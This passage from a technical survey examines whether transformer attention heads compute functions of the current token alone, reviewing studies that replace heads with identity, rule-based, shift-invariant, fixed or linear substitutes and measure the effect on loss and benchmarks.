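| Identity | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Zero output | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Identity attention didn't beat zero output on any of the six tasks, in either the smaller or the larger RoBERTa. This is consistent with about 90% of the average patterns containing a diagonal, because Hassid and colleagues counted attention to neighbouring words as part of the diagonal. The neighbours matter a lot for names, where the score rises from 0.55 with the identity to 0.77 with the Toeplitz pattern, which differs from the identity only by including attention to other positions.

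The result provides little evidence about any single head. When all 144 heads use the identity pattern, each one writes at full strength, including those that normally attend mostly to a sink. The resulting damage could hide a useful contribution from a few current-token heads. In addition, the classifier receives the vector at every position and can learn its own transformation of the current token, so it may compensate for whatever zeroing the heads removes.

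Task scores can also understate the effect of a replacement. When Hassid and colleagues tested the models on filling in masked words, the task the models were trained on, using average patterns in every head raised the loss by roughly 1 to 1.5. They suspect this is because the models are specialised for this task and adapt to it less easily, not because it needs more attention. Identity tests usually measure loss, so the larger figure is more relevant to them.

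Replacing half of the heads cost almost nothing on the tasks. To choose which half, Hassid and colleagues gave each head a mixture of its real pattern A and its average pattern C,

B = λA + (1 − λ)C,

and let training set λ for each head along with the classifier. They then replaced the heads with the smallest λ. One could rank heads by how well they tolerate the identity in the same way, with the identity matrix in place of C.

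### Patterns written as rules

A handwritten pattern tests a specific claim about a head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and a short rule can describe where such a head should attend. In a 2022 replication, Adam Scherlis reportedly recovered 99% of a loss difference with an exact previous-token pattern, but only about 65% with a simple induction pattern. If so, a one-line rule describes the previous-token head almost completely but induction heads much less well. Chan and colleagues' work on what induction heads need from the first layer suggests the same.

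Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write the rules. They studied BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, 1,664 heads in all, and proceeded as follows:

1. Record a head's attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.
2. Give Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights and ask for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix.
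3. Score the function against the real patterns, show Claude its best and worst cases, and ask for one revision.
4. Pool the programs and give each head the one that fits it best, even if Claude wrote it for another head.

The score is the overlap between the real pattern A and the program's pattern Â,

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij),

which is 1 for a perfect match. For GPT-2, the average over heads is 0.69 in the main text and 0.61 in an appendix table. The step of pooling matters a good deal: for about 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head.

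This score compares attention patterns, not outputs. Suppose a head puts half its weight on the current token and half on an earlier copy with the same value vector. An identity program would give the same output, but it overlaps with only half of each row, so it scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A program that reads the text could match the pattern by spreading attention over all copies of the current token, but its high score wouldn't show that attending to the earlier copies leaves the output unchanged.

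Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in GPT-2 and the two Llama-type models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average in the most favourable case, an increase of about 0.15 in loss, which isn't small. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using the programs worked better than zeroing the same heads at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the best-fitting heads are largely attention sinks that the model can do without.

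As another control, the researchers sorted the programs into six categories and gave each head one from the wrong category. Replacing the first 5–10% of heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, far more than setting their output to zero. This control is less useful than it looks, because a sink head that suddenly reads from ordinary words can do more harm than a missing head. Almost any sensible pattern would therefore beat the control. The categories also overlap too much to pass the researchers' own test of distinctness.

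The instructions to Claude list attention to the current token as one of the positional patterns to look for. The example they include, head L0H1 of GPT-2 small, is very close to the identity. On one sentence, nearly every token puts more than 95% of its attention on itself, and the remaining weights are tiny, such as 0.022 from a full stop to an earlier punctuation mark. Hayes and colleagues report that programs attending to the first token dominate GPT-2's early layers and that syntactic programs are more common in the middle layers. They don't give a separate perplexity figure for programs that attend to the current token.

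### Shift-invariant patterns

L0H1 also appears in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026), which searches for heads whose attention depends only on distance. In these shift-invariant patterns, the weight A_ij depends only on i − j. The identity puts all the weight at distance 0, a previous-token pattern puts it all at distance 1, and others spread it over several distances.

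Thornton averages each head's attention over a few texts, makes the average matrix symmetric, and checks how much it changes when all positions move along together. If π is the matrix that shifts the positions and R is the symmetrised average, the change is

‖πR − Rπ‖ / (‖π‖ ‖R‖),

averaged over all shifts and divided by the same quantity for a random matrix. A head scoring below 0.5 counts as positional, and one scoring above 0.9 as a content head. The identity scores exactly 0, because πI = Iπ for every shift. But a clean previous-token pattern also scores low, since shifting it changes only a few entries at the edges, so the score can't tell the two apart.

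Thornton next replaces the positional heads' attention with fixed patterns. For each head, Thornton averages the mean pattern along every diagonal, rescales the rows to sum to 1, and uses the result on all texts. The controls apply to an equal number of content heads. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the original model's.

| Model | Heads replaced | Positional heads, shift-invariant | Content heads, uniform | Content heads, own average |
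|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 of 72 | 1.017 | 1.444 | 1.015 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 144 | 1.025 | 1.889 | 0.998 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4 of 384 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| GPT-2 large | 11 of 720 | 0.997 | 1.054 | 1.001 |

In GPT-2 small, replacing six of the seven heads together causes an increase of only 0.3%. The seventh, L0H4, is close to the threshold and accounts for most of the increase when all seven are replaced. L0H1 has the best score and qualified with every set of texts Thornton averaged over. The six also include L4H7, the head in the fifth layer whose pattern Yamagiwa and colleagues found nearly diagonal. For these two heads, the replacement was probably close to identity attention, although Thornton doesn't report which distances receive the attention weight.

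The positional heads also seem to contribute to the model's predictions. When Thornton zeroed GPT-2 small's heads one at a time, perplexity rose by nearly 3% on average, and by about the same amount for positional and content heads. Replacing six positional heads at once therefore raised perplexity roughly a tenth as much as removing one head typically does. These are averages, and L0H1 or L4H7 might matter much less than the rest, but most studies of fixed patterns need this comparison with removal as a control.

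The uniform control is less helpful, because Thornton used it only on content heads. It shows that those heads need more than a plain average of the text. We don't know how the positional heads would do under uniform attention or the identity pattern. The last column shows that content heads also tolerated their own average patterns, even though they had the worst scores for shift invariance. Tolerating its average pattern therefore doesn't show that a head depends only on position, let alone only on the current token.

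A test on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, makes a fairer comparison. Using shift-invariant patterns in its ten positional heads left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.998 times the original, while doing the same in ten content heads raised it by 12.8%. The selection therefore picks out heads that suit such patterns. A test for current-token heads could compare the fitted mixture in each head with two shift-invariant patterns, one with all its weight at distance 0 and the other with all its weight at distance 1.

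### Patterns fixed during training

In the studies so far, the experimenter changed the attention pattern after training had finished. Others fix the pattern earlier and let the rest of the model train around it. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, do this to save computing time. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the model normally for half of the run.
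2. Record every head's attention patterns on a set of texts.
3. Calculate each head's average pattern and how far the individual patterns vary around it.
4. Take the 25% of heads that vary least and fix each one at its average.
5. Finish training. The value and output weights of the fixed heads continue to learn, but their patterns stay the same.

To save memory, each fixed pattern combines a preference for certain positions, α, with a preference for certain distances, ρ:

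A_ij ∝ exp(α_j + ρ_(i−j)), for j up to i.

This raised perplexity by 0.77%, from 23.86 to 24.05, in a model with 124 million parameters, and by 0.51% in a model with a billion parameters.

The formula could produce a diagonal if ρ_0 were much larger than the other distance terms. A perfectly diagonal head would be selected first, because its pattern never varies. But the selected heads mostly spread their attention widely. In the smaller model, they put 19% of their attention on the latest 64 tokens, including the current one, compared with 41% for unselected heads in the same layers. If 19% is the average across the 36 selected heads, at most six of them can be pure diagonals.

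The selection rule partly explains this, since squared differences penalise sharp patterns. Suppose a head attends entirely to its own position in 90% of texts and entirely to the previous one in the rest. The variance for that row is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Suppose another head spreads its attention evenly over 100 of 1,000 positions, a different 100 in every text. Each weight is 0.01 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the variances add up to only 0.009. This head ranks higher under the rule because its variance is 20 times lower, although the nearly diagonal head does almost the same thing each time. Li and colleagues note that variance depends on how concentrated attention is, and also show that it still predicts how much replacing a head harms performance after controlling for how diffuse the head's attention is.

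A small final increase in perplexity doesn't show that the heads had been following their average patterns all along. Once a pattern is fixed, the head's value and output weights can adjust to it, other heads can take over what that head no longer does, and later layers can adapt to the new output. When Li and colleagues fixed the 36 chosen heads halfway through training, perplexity rose by 5.1% at first, but the increase shrank to 0.67% after 2,500 more updates. When they fixed heads only after training, so that the model had no chance to adapt, perplexity rose by 8.2%.

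Adaptation can even reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues also tried selecting heads by how much each replacement changed the residual stream. Replacing these heads did less damage at first than replacing the original 36 (4.1%), but more by the end (0.79%). They then gave the original 36 heads randomly generated patterns of the same mathematical form, unrelated to how the heads had attended. The final damage was just under 0.8%, against 0.66% with the heads' own average patterns. Since random patterns did nearly as well, this test can't reveal much about the original heads.

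Deleting the 36 heads altogether also had little effect. Over three training runs, the final increase was 0.81% with the heads removed and 0.66% with their patterns fixed. The fixed patterns therefore helped somewhat, but the model could learn to do without most of what the heads had done.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced learned attention patterns with positional ones, and Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that translation models lose little from the change. Successful training with a head fixed on the current token shows that such a head is compatible with good performance, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Training can also accommodate the opposite restriction, since Zhai's models did slightly better with the own-value direction removed from every head.

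An experimenter can test what a head does at some stage of training by replacing its attention pattern at that checkpoint and measuring the loss before any further updates. Li and colleagues did this for single heads halfway through training, replacing each head's pattern with its fitted average. The five kinds of pattern they compared did not include the identity pattern.

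## Predicting a head's output without the rest of the context

Replacing a head's attention pattern with a fixed one tests a guess about where the head reads. Another method is to leave the pattern unchanged and predict the head's output from only the current token's identity, a shortened text, or the residual stream at a single position. This avoids a weakness of the identity-attention test, which a head fails if it divides its attention between its own position and the start token, even when the current token determines its output.

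### Averaging the output for each token

A head that computes a current-token function writes the same vector every time a given token comes up. An experimenter can check for this by collecting the head's output at many positions, grouping the outputs by current token and averaging each group. The averages form a lookup table m(t) with one vector per token. No other function of the current token comes closer to the real outputs in average squared distance, so a head can't fail the test because the experimenter guessed the wrong function.

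Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 2 and 4 at two occurrences of token X and −1 at both occurrences of token Y. The overall average is 1, so the total variance is (1² + 3² + 2² + 2²)/4 = 4.5. The averages for X and Y are 3 and −1, each 2 away from the overall average, so the variance between tokens is 2² = 4. The outputs at X are each 1 away from their average and the outputs at Y don't vary, so the variance within tokens is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The current token explains 4/4.5 of the variance, or about 89%.

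For vectors, squared distances take the place of squared differences. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, give the general formula:

V = Σ_t p_t ‖m(t) − m‖² + Σ_t p_t V_t,

where p_t is the share of positions that hold token t, m is the overall average and V_t is the variance among the outputs at t. The first sum is the part between tokens and the second is the part within them. (A head that writes a constant has no variance to split, so the percentage is undefined.)

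The split doesn't show whether the remaining 11% affects the model's predictions. To test this, one can replace the head's output with m(t) and measure the loss. But this head's output would then be 3 at every X, a value it never produces. Replacing each output with one from a randomly chosen occurrence of the same token avoids this problem and gives the same percentage. The squared error at X is 0 or 4 with equal chance, and at Y it is always 0, for an average of 1. Choosing replacements from all positions regardless of token gives an average squared error of 9. Matching the tokens removes 8/9 of that error, or 89%.

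Small samples make a head's output look more dependent on the current token than it is. If every token occurred only once, each output would equal its own average and any head would score 100%. If each token occurs n times, a head that outputs pure noise has an expected score of about 1/n, which is 50% for two occurrences and 1% for a hundred. Computing the averages on some texts and measuring the errors on others corrects for this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) does so for two of its models by assigning alternate documents to two halves. It also keeps only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which cover roughly two-thirds of the positions in its texts.

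The formula also weights each token by how often it occurs, so "the" and the comma can dominate the result. Tokens can differ a lot in how much their vectors vary. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that in the middle of BERT-base, the vectors for "once" and "winked" have almost the same average squared length, 494 and 486, but variances of 254 and 81. A head could therefore get a low score because of a few common tokens, even if its output closely follows the current token for most of the vocabulary. It helps to report the split separately for different groups of tokens.

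Those two variances describe the whole hidden state, which is also what Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured in the rest of their study. They used about 12 million vectors from six models of the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. In all six, the share of variance within tokens rose with depth, as one would expect if each layer adds context. This share can't show which heads added the context, or whether some added none. Finding that out requires applying the same formula to each head's output.

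### What the leftover variance consists of

Variation within a token doesn't have to come from other tokens. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position i of text c into four parts:

x_(c,i) = μ + pos_i + ctx_c + rest_(c,i).

Here μ is the overall average, pos_i is what position i has in common across texts, and ctx_c is what text c has in common across positions. They found that the position parts trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, and that the text parts cluster by topic. In a model like GPT-2, whose value vectors carry position information, a first-layer head that attended only to the current token would write slightly different vectors for the same token at positions 10 and 200. The token split would count this difference as variance within the token, although no other token affected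 the output. Adding a position term to the token average separates out this variance.

The text part is useful for the opposite reason. The trained attention layer described earlier wrote nearly the same vector everywhere in a text but a different one in each text. Almost all its variance would therefore be in ctx_c, and it would score low on the token split across many texts.

One can test a suspected source of the leftover variance by adding it to the grouping. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) groups hidden states by current token and by the task that generated the text. The share of variance left within these groups shrinks as the context grows and the model infers the task, and is smaller in later layers. Token and task together explain most of the variance near the end of a long text. This combined figure doesn't separate the token's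 share from the task's, so a high value wouldn't support the claim that a head reduces to current-token behaviour.

### Prediction is not dependence

The token average can also accurately predict the output of a head that reads other tokens. Suppose that "urs" occurs in a collection of texts only as part of "Dursley", after "D". A previous-token head reads "D" at every "urs" and writes the same vector each time. The current token then predicts the output perfectly, even though replacing "D" with another token would change that output. Less extreme cases are common because every token has typical neighbours. The part between tokens therefore includes anything the head regularly reads from those neighbours.

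Adler and colleagues' work shows how far averages can go for heads that do read context. For each head they estimate W_st, the average attention that token s pays to token t when t is present, and μ_t, the average vector that the head writes when it reads t. If each token occurs once, the predicted output at a position holding s is

Σ_t Â_st μ_t, where Â_st = W_st / Σ_u W_su,

with both sums running over the tokens present in the text up to that point. The prediction ignores their order.

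They replaced every head's output with these predictions at positions holding one of the 1,000 tokens, in Pythia models of three sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Up to about training step 100, the substitution changed the loss by only a few thousandths, while the loss itself fell by more than 3. This effect began to grow around step 128, grew steeply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models, and kept growing afterwards.

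The substitute depends on which tokens are in the text, so this result is not evidence that heads early in training are current-token heads. At that stage, the heads attend to each kind of token roughly in proportion to how often it appears, which means they average over the whole text. A pure token average, m(t), would be a stricter replacement, but a good loss with it would still leave the problem of "D" and "urs".

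### Cutting the context off

Removing the earlier tokens addresses that problem. Cutting the text to a start token and "urs" stops a previous-token head from attending to "D", so its output changes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used truncated prompts to test whether early layers specialise in local processing. The team ran a model on prompts from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. It then cut each prompt to its last few tokens, ran the model again and compared the two streams at the final token. Residual streams share a large common component that makes any two look similar, so the team subtracted the average stream before taking the cosine similarity.

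With the last five tokens kept, the median similarity was high in the early layers, but below 1 even at the start. It fell gradually until about layer 10, then levelled off, with a rise at the very end. With ten tokens kept, it was still usually below 1. The most important comparison here is with keeping only the current token and a start token, which gave much lower similarity than keeping five tokens. This gap was already there after the first layer.

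So the first layer as a whole doesn't compute a function of the current token alone, because it has already brought in some information from neighbouring tokens. But a single previous-token head could account for much of the gap, and the other heads in the layer might ignore context entirely.

The team suggests squaring the similarities to make them easier to interpret. A cosine of 0.9 means that about 81% of the squared length is shared, so even a similarity this high leaves nearly a fifth unexplained.

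Similarity also varied widely between kinds of token, which the medians don't show. With ten tokens kept, similarity after the first layer was extremely high for alphabetic tokens, including word fragments, that weren't on a short list of common words. It was notably lower for the common words, such as "of" and "the", and lower still for full stops, commas and newlines. The team guesses that a model has to assemble fragments into words before it can do much else with them, whereas a comma's meaning is clear immediately, so the model can start collecting information from further back at that position. The high similarity for fragments doesn't mean that their vectors depend on the fragment alone, because the ten tokens normally include the rest of the word.

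Adler and colleagues ran a related comparison, using each token's average vector over real texts instead of its vector in one text. They fed the model a start token and one other token, and compared the result with that token's real average, layer by layer. They also predicted the averages from the typical attention between tokens. These are the centred cosine similarities, averaged over layers:

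| Model | Token on its own | With typical attention to other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.797 | 0.907 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.686 | 0.830 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.521 | 0.816 |

Averaging over texts removes most of what is specific to any one text, so this is a lenient test of the token on its own. The token alone still does worse in every model, and much worse in the largest. The gap may be smaller for rarer tokens, because the 1,000 most frequent ones include the punctuation and common words that Google DeepMind's study found to be sensitive to context.

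### Running the cut on a single head

Both studies compared whole residual streams, which can hide a change in one head's output. Suppose the token embedding contributes a vector of length 3 to the stream, and a head adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Suppose also that cutting the context replaces the head's vector with another of length 1, at right angles to both. The two streams are then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two head outputs is 0, but the similarity between the streams is 9/10 because both contain the same embedding, which doesn't depend on the context.

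A version for one head needs only small changes:

1. Run the model on full texts and record the head's output h_i at many positions.
2. For each position, run the model on a start token followed by t_i alone, and record the head's output h′_i.
3. Divide the average of ‖h_i − h′_i‖² by the variance of h_i. A result of 0 means that the head writes the same vector with and without the context.
4. Repeat with the last two, five and ten tokens, to see how much context the head needs if one is not enough.
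5. Write h′_i into the run on the full text, and measure the change in loss.

The squared distance in step 3 is safer than cosine similarity, which ignores length. If nothing were subtracted first, a head whose output pointed in the same direction in isolation as in context, but was twice as long, would have a cosine similarity of 1.

The start-token case passes this test. Both positions the head attends to remain in the shortened text with the same scores, so the softmax divides the attention as before and the output doesn't change. Same-token attention in the first layer also passes if the head puts no weight on the start. Otherwise, its output can depend on the number of copies of the token, and shortening the text correctly reveals this dependence.

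The three tests so far can disagree, and the disagreements help identify the head:

| Head | Identity attention | Token average | Cut to start and current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, attention split between itself and the start | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Previous-token head, at a fragment that always follows the same token | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Second layer, diagonal pattern, after a head that brings in the previous token | Passes | Fails | Fails |

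In the last row, cutting the context changes the first-layer head's output, and therefore the second-layer head's input at its own position. A test for a current-position function would instead run the earlier layers on the full text and hide the other positions only from the tested head.

Cutting a text down to its last token also changes that token's position, for example from 200 to 1. In GPT-2 this changes the token's embedding, and with rotary encoding it changes the token's distance to the start. An experimenter can give the token its original position number so that the only difference is the missing text.

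Some tokens behave abnormally in short texts for another reason. Google DeepMind's team notes that models sometimes use an early full stop or newline as a "resting position", giving it a very long vector, much like an attention sink. A full stop from the middle of a page may become a resting position when the cut puts it right after the start token. A head can then appear to depend on context at full stops because the short text is unusual. Putting unrelated text before the token, instead of nothing, reduces this risk and follows the definition of a current-token function more directly.

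### Effective embeddings

To study a later head, some researchers assume that the early layers process only the current token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) does this for L10H7, a head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, this head attends back to that word and lowers that word's score, so it is clearly not a current-token head. But to analyse its weights, the researchers needed a vector representing the head's input at an earlier position, and they wanted that vector to depend only on the token there.

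They used the effective embedding, the output of the first feedforward part when it receives only the token's embedding:

E(t) = MLP₀(W_E(t)).

The effective embedding contains no information about other tokens because it omits the first layer's attention entirely, rather than setting it to the identity. If the first-layer heads transform the current token, as three of them did in the induction study, the effective embedding also omits that transformation. One could include it by adding each head's W_OV W_E(t) before the feedforward part.

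A surprising result about GPT-2 motivated the use of MLP₀(W_E) instead of W_E alone. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first layer, the loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers can evidently do without the raw embedding. But in that experiment the first-layer heads had run on the full text and the feedforward part had received their output, so the result doesn't show that later layers can do without the context those heads supply.

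The token-only vector predicted what L10H7 writes fairly well. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, passing a token's effective embedding through the head's OV map put that token among the ten most suppressed. On real text, the figure was 78.2% for pairs of positions with more than 10% attention. The top ten out of about 50,000 tokens is a loose criterion, but the token-only analysis roughly predicts what happens in context.

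The effective embedding was worse at predicting where the head attends. In cases where L10H7 helped most, McDougall and colleagues selected the two earlier tokens that received the most attention. At those positions, they kept only the part of the head's key input that points along the token's effective embedding. The median attention weight fell by 0.09, a large drop given an average of 0.21. Much of the attention therefore depends on other parts of the key input.

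They then tried a better substitute, the "context-free residual state". They ran the model on the text with every attention weight set to zero except those on the start token and the current one, and took the residual stream just before L10H7. The median fall was now 0.06. This state still contains nothing about the other tokens, so part of the first shortfall came from leaving out processing of the token itself, not from missing context. The smaller fall can't be credited to the heads alone, because the new state adds both attention to the current and start tokens and the feedforward parts of all ten earlier layers, where the effective embedding has only the first.

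Setting attention weights to zero is a convenient alternative to cutting the text because it keeps every token at its original position. But removing the other positions before the softmax can give a different result from removing them after it. In "[start] X Y X", the same-token head puts 0.5 on each X. Zeroing the weight on the earlier X after the softmax makes the head write 0.5 × 2 = 1. Removing the earlier positions before the softmax moves their weight to the last X, so the head writes 2, as it does in the full text, and the test correctly classifies it as a current-token head.

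### Transcoders that can choose the identity pattern

A researcher can also train a substitute for the attention layer and look at how much context the substitute ends up using. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report an attempt of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. Their multitoken transcoder predicts the output of a layer from the residual stream entering it, using a large set of learned features. Each feature f works in three steps. An encoder computes how active the feature is at each position, a_f(x_j). An attention step moves that activity between positions, using a mixture of the patterns of the layer's real heads and, if desired, the identity pattern:

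A^f = c_(f,0) I + Σ_h c_(f,h) A^h.

A decoder then writes the feature's vector at the destination, scaled by the activity that arrives there. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the mixing weights c to reduce the squared error, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. A feature with weight only on the identity pattern just transforms its own position.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When the target was the residual stream after the whole layer, many features attended only to the current token. This is unsurprising because that target includes the output of the feedforward part, which processes each position separately. When the target was the output of attention alone, far fewer features did this, but some remained. The researchers take these as a sign that attention heads do some purely local computation.

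This tentatively supports the idea that some of what heads do is local, in a model whose heads nobody had selected for looking local. It is unclear how much is local, because they give no counts and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. They also don't say whether the identity pattern was available when attention alone was the target. Even without it, a feature could read only the current token by relying on heads with diagonal patterns.

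The transcoder's features don't correspond to individual heads. When the researchers limited each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. If several heads share a local computation, testing them one at a time could miss it, since each head may also do something that depends on context.

Another common kind of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The team isn't sure what these features do, but suggests they may respond to changes between neighbouring tokens, as an edge detector does in an image. Such a feature reads strongly from its own position but still depends on context.

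### Replacing attention layers with a linear map

Transcoders can still move information between positions. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, remove that possibility. To make models faster, they replace whole attention layers with a linear map of the current position's vector. They run the model on 256 text samples, record the vector x_i entering each attention layer and the output y_i at the same position, and find the best linear prediction:

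ŷ_i = W x_i + b, with W = C_yx C_xx⁻¹ and b = E[y] − W E[x].

C_xx is the covariance of the inputs, and C_yx is the covariance between outputs and inputs. The formula gives the linear map with the smallest average squared error, with no further training. If every head had identity attention, the layer would also be a linear map of the normalised x_i, with W fixed at the sum of the heads' OV maps. Here W is fitted to the data, so a layer with identity attention at a fifth of full strength can fit just as well.

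To decide which layers to replace, Erdogan and colleagues compute Σ(1 − ρ_k²), an upper bound on the error of the best linear fit relative to the variance of y. The ρ_k are canonical correlations, which measure how closely matched directions in the input and output vary together. The bound is very loose. With 4,000 dimensions and every ρ_k at 0.9, it is 760, while the true relative error can never exceed 1. The bound can be used to rank layers, but it doesn't measure how predictable any of them is.

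The table gives average accuracy over eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Removing attention layers outright is the necessary control. The last column shows how much of the resulting drop in accuracy the linear map avoids.

| Model (original accuracy) | Attention layers replaced | Linear map | Layers removed | Drop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (70.2) | 8 of 32 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 75% |
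| | 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49% |
| | 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (70.2) | 8 of 32 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 0% |
| | 12 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 52% |
| | 16 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (63.6) | 12 of 32 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 59% |
| | 16 | 56.8 | 50.2 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (76.0) | 48 of 80 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 16% |
| | 54 | 65.4 | 48.3 | 62% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 1% for 12 layers of the DeepSeek model, but the table shows a drop of 1.2 points.

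Llama-3.1-8B scores 69.8 whether eight of its attention layers, a quarter of the total, are made linear or removed. Accuracy on these benchmarks therefore hardly depends on those layers, so keeping it after making them linear is not strong evidence that they only transform the current position. The 75% for Mistral-7B is calculated from a gap of only 0.8 points. The rows with 12 layers are more informative, because removing that many does some damage and replacing them with a function of the current position prevents about half of it. The comparison isn't exact. The removal method originally chose its layers by a different criterion, so the two columns may refer to different layers.

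The averages also combine very different results. With 16 linear layers, Mistral-7B falls from 83.8 to 76.7 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and from 65.3 to 33.0 on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25. MMLU is the only one of the eight benchmarks that Erdogan and colleagues ran with worked examples in the prompt, and the replaced layers may have been needed to use those examples. But MMLU also tests more specialised knowledge, and the scores don't show which difference explains the larger drop.

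Even a perfect linear fit would establish only a current-position function. At most one of the replaced layers in each model can be the first, and in the others the linear map can use context that earlier layers have added to its input. A test for a current-token function would have to predict the output from the token's embedding, or from the vector at that position when the model is given only the start token and the current token.

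A good linear fit also doesn't show that the layer reads only its own position. Suppose a first-layer head copies information about "river" to the position of "bank", and a second-layer head attends to "river" and copies the same information again. The vector at "bank" already contains that information, so a linear map of that vector can reproduce the second head's output without any attention to "river". Changing the vector at "river" while keeping the vector at "bank" fixed would show that the second head still reads from "river".

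Erdogan and colleagues fit whole layers, but the same formula works for the output of a single head. In the first layer of a model without position in the values, the token average is better, because it also captures the nonlinear functions that a head can compute by varying its attention to the start token. In deeper layers, no lookup table can cover every possible x_i, so a linear map is a reasonable first attempt. If it fails, a small feedforward network trained on the same pairs of x_i and h_i would show whether the head's output depends on other positions or is just a nonlinear function of x_i.

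## Why a trained head would attend to its own position

Even when a linear map of the current vector can replace a head, it isn't obvious what the model gains from that head. Every layer already has a feedforward part that transforms each position separately and can compute functions that no linear map can. Theory narrows down the possible uses and drawbacks of a current-token head, and the weights of trained heads show which tokens some of them match.

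### Re-encoding a token

With identity attention, a head adds W_OV x_i to the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the vector at position i changes from x_i to

x_i + W_OV x_i = (I + W_OV) x_i.

In GPT-2 small, W_OV has rank at most 64, so it maps at least 704 of the 768 independent directions in the head's input to zero.

For example, a token's vector might be (3, 1), where the first entry records some property of the token. If W_OV copies the first entry and adds it to the second, the result is (3, 4). If it subtracts the first entry from itself, the property disappears and the result is (0, 1). If it adds the first entry to itself, the result is (6, 1). Each of these operations takes up one of the head's 64 dimensions. Copying lets a head put a token's properties in the part of the stream that a later head reads.

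Normalisation divides the residual stream by its spread s before the head reads it, so the map is closer to I + W_OV/s. The same weights therefore change a long vector proportionally less than a short one.

The contributions of several such heads add up. The paper *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* gives an equation for a one-layer model without feedforward parts. If every head in that model had identity attention, the direct path and the heads' terms would merge into one table, W_U (I + Σ_h W_OV^h) W_E. Twelve heads of rank 64 can together reach rank 768, the full width of GPT-2 small, so its first layer could in principle apply any linear map to each position in this way.

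A head that attends only to its own position applies a linear map to the vector there. Two positions with the same vector will still have identical vectors afterwards, and a linear map can't write something only when two properties occur together. A later head could also do the re-encoding itself. If its query is W_Q (I + W_OV) x_i, it could produce the same query without the earlier head by using the single matrix W_Q (I + W_OV), which has no higher rank than W_Q. The earlier head might still help because one re-encoded copy could serve many later heads, or because the copy could occupy directions where other heads write little, making it easier to read. Both explanations are guesses. The induction heads in Redwood Research's model did rely on a transformed current token, but they may simply have adapted to it during training.

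### Building a feedforward layer out of heads

A head that divides its attention between its own position and a fixed token, such as the start token, can compute more than a linear map. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, use this to rebuild an entire feedforward layer. Such a layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, z = v·x_i, applies an activation function to z, and adds a fixed vector w scaled by the result. For the activation function SiLU, defined as zσ(z), one head can replace one neuron:

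1. Add a bias token to the text, with a 1 in an extra dimension and zeros everywhere else.
2. Mask the attention so that each position can attend only to itself and the bias token.
3. Choose queries and keys that give the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −z. The softmax then puts 1/(1 + e^(−z)) = σ(z) on the position itself.
4. Choose an OV map that turns x_i into z w and the bias token into zero.

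The head writes σ(z) z w, which is exactly the neuron's output. For z = 2, it puts 0.88 of its attention on the current position and writes 1.76 w. For z = −2, it puts 0.12 there and writes −0.24 w. Rescaled versions of SiLU approximate other activation functions. For GeLU, which GPT-2 uses, the error never exceeds about 0.02. Without the bias token, each position could attend only to itself, so the head would be linear.

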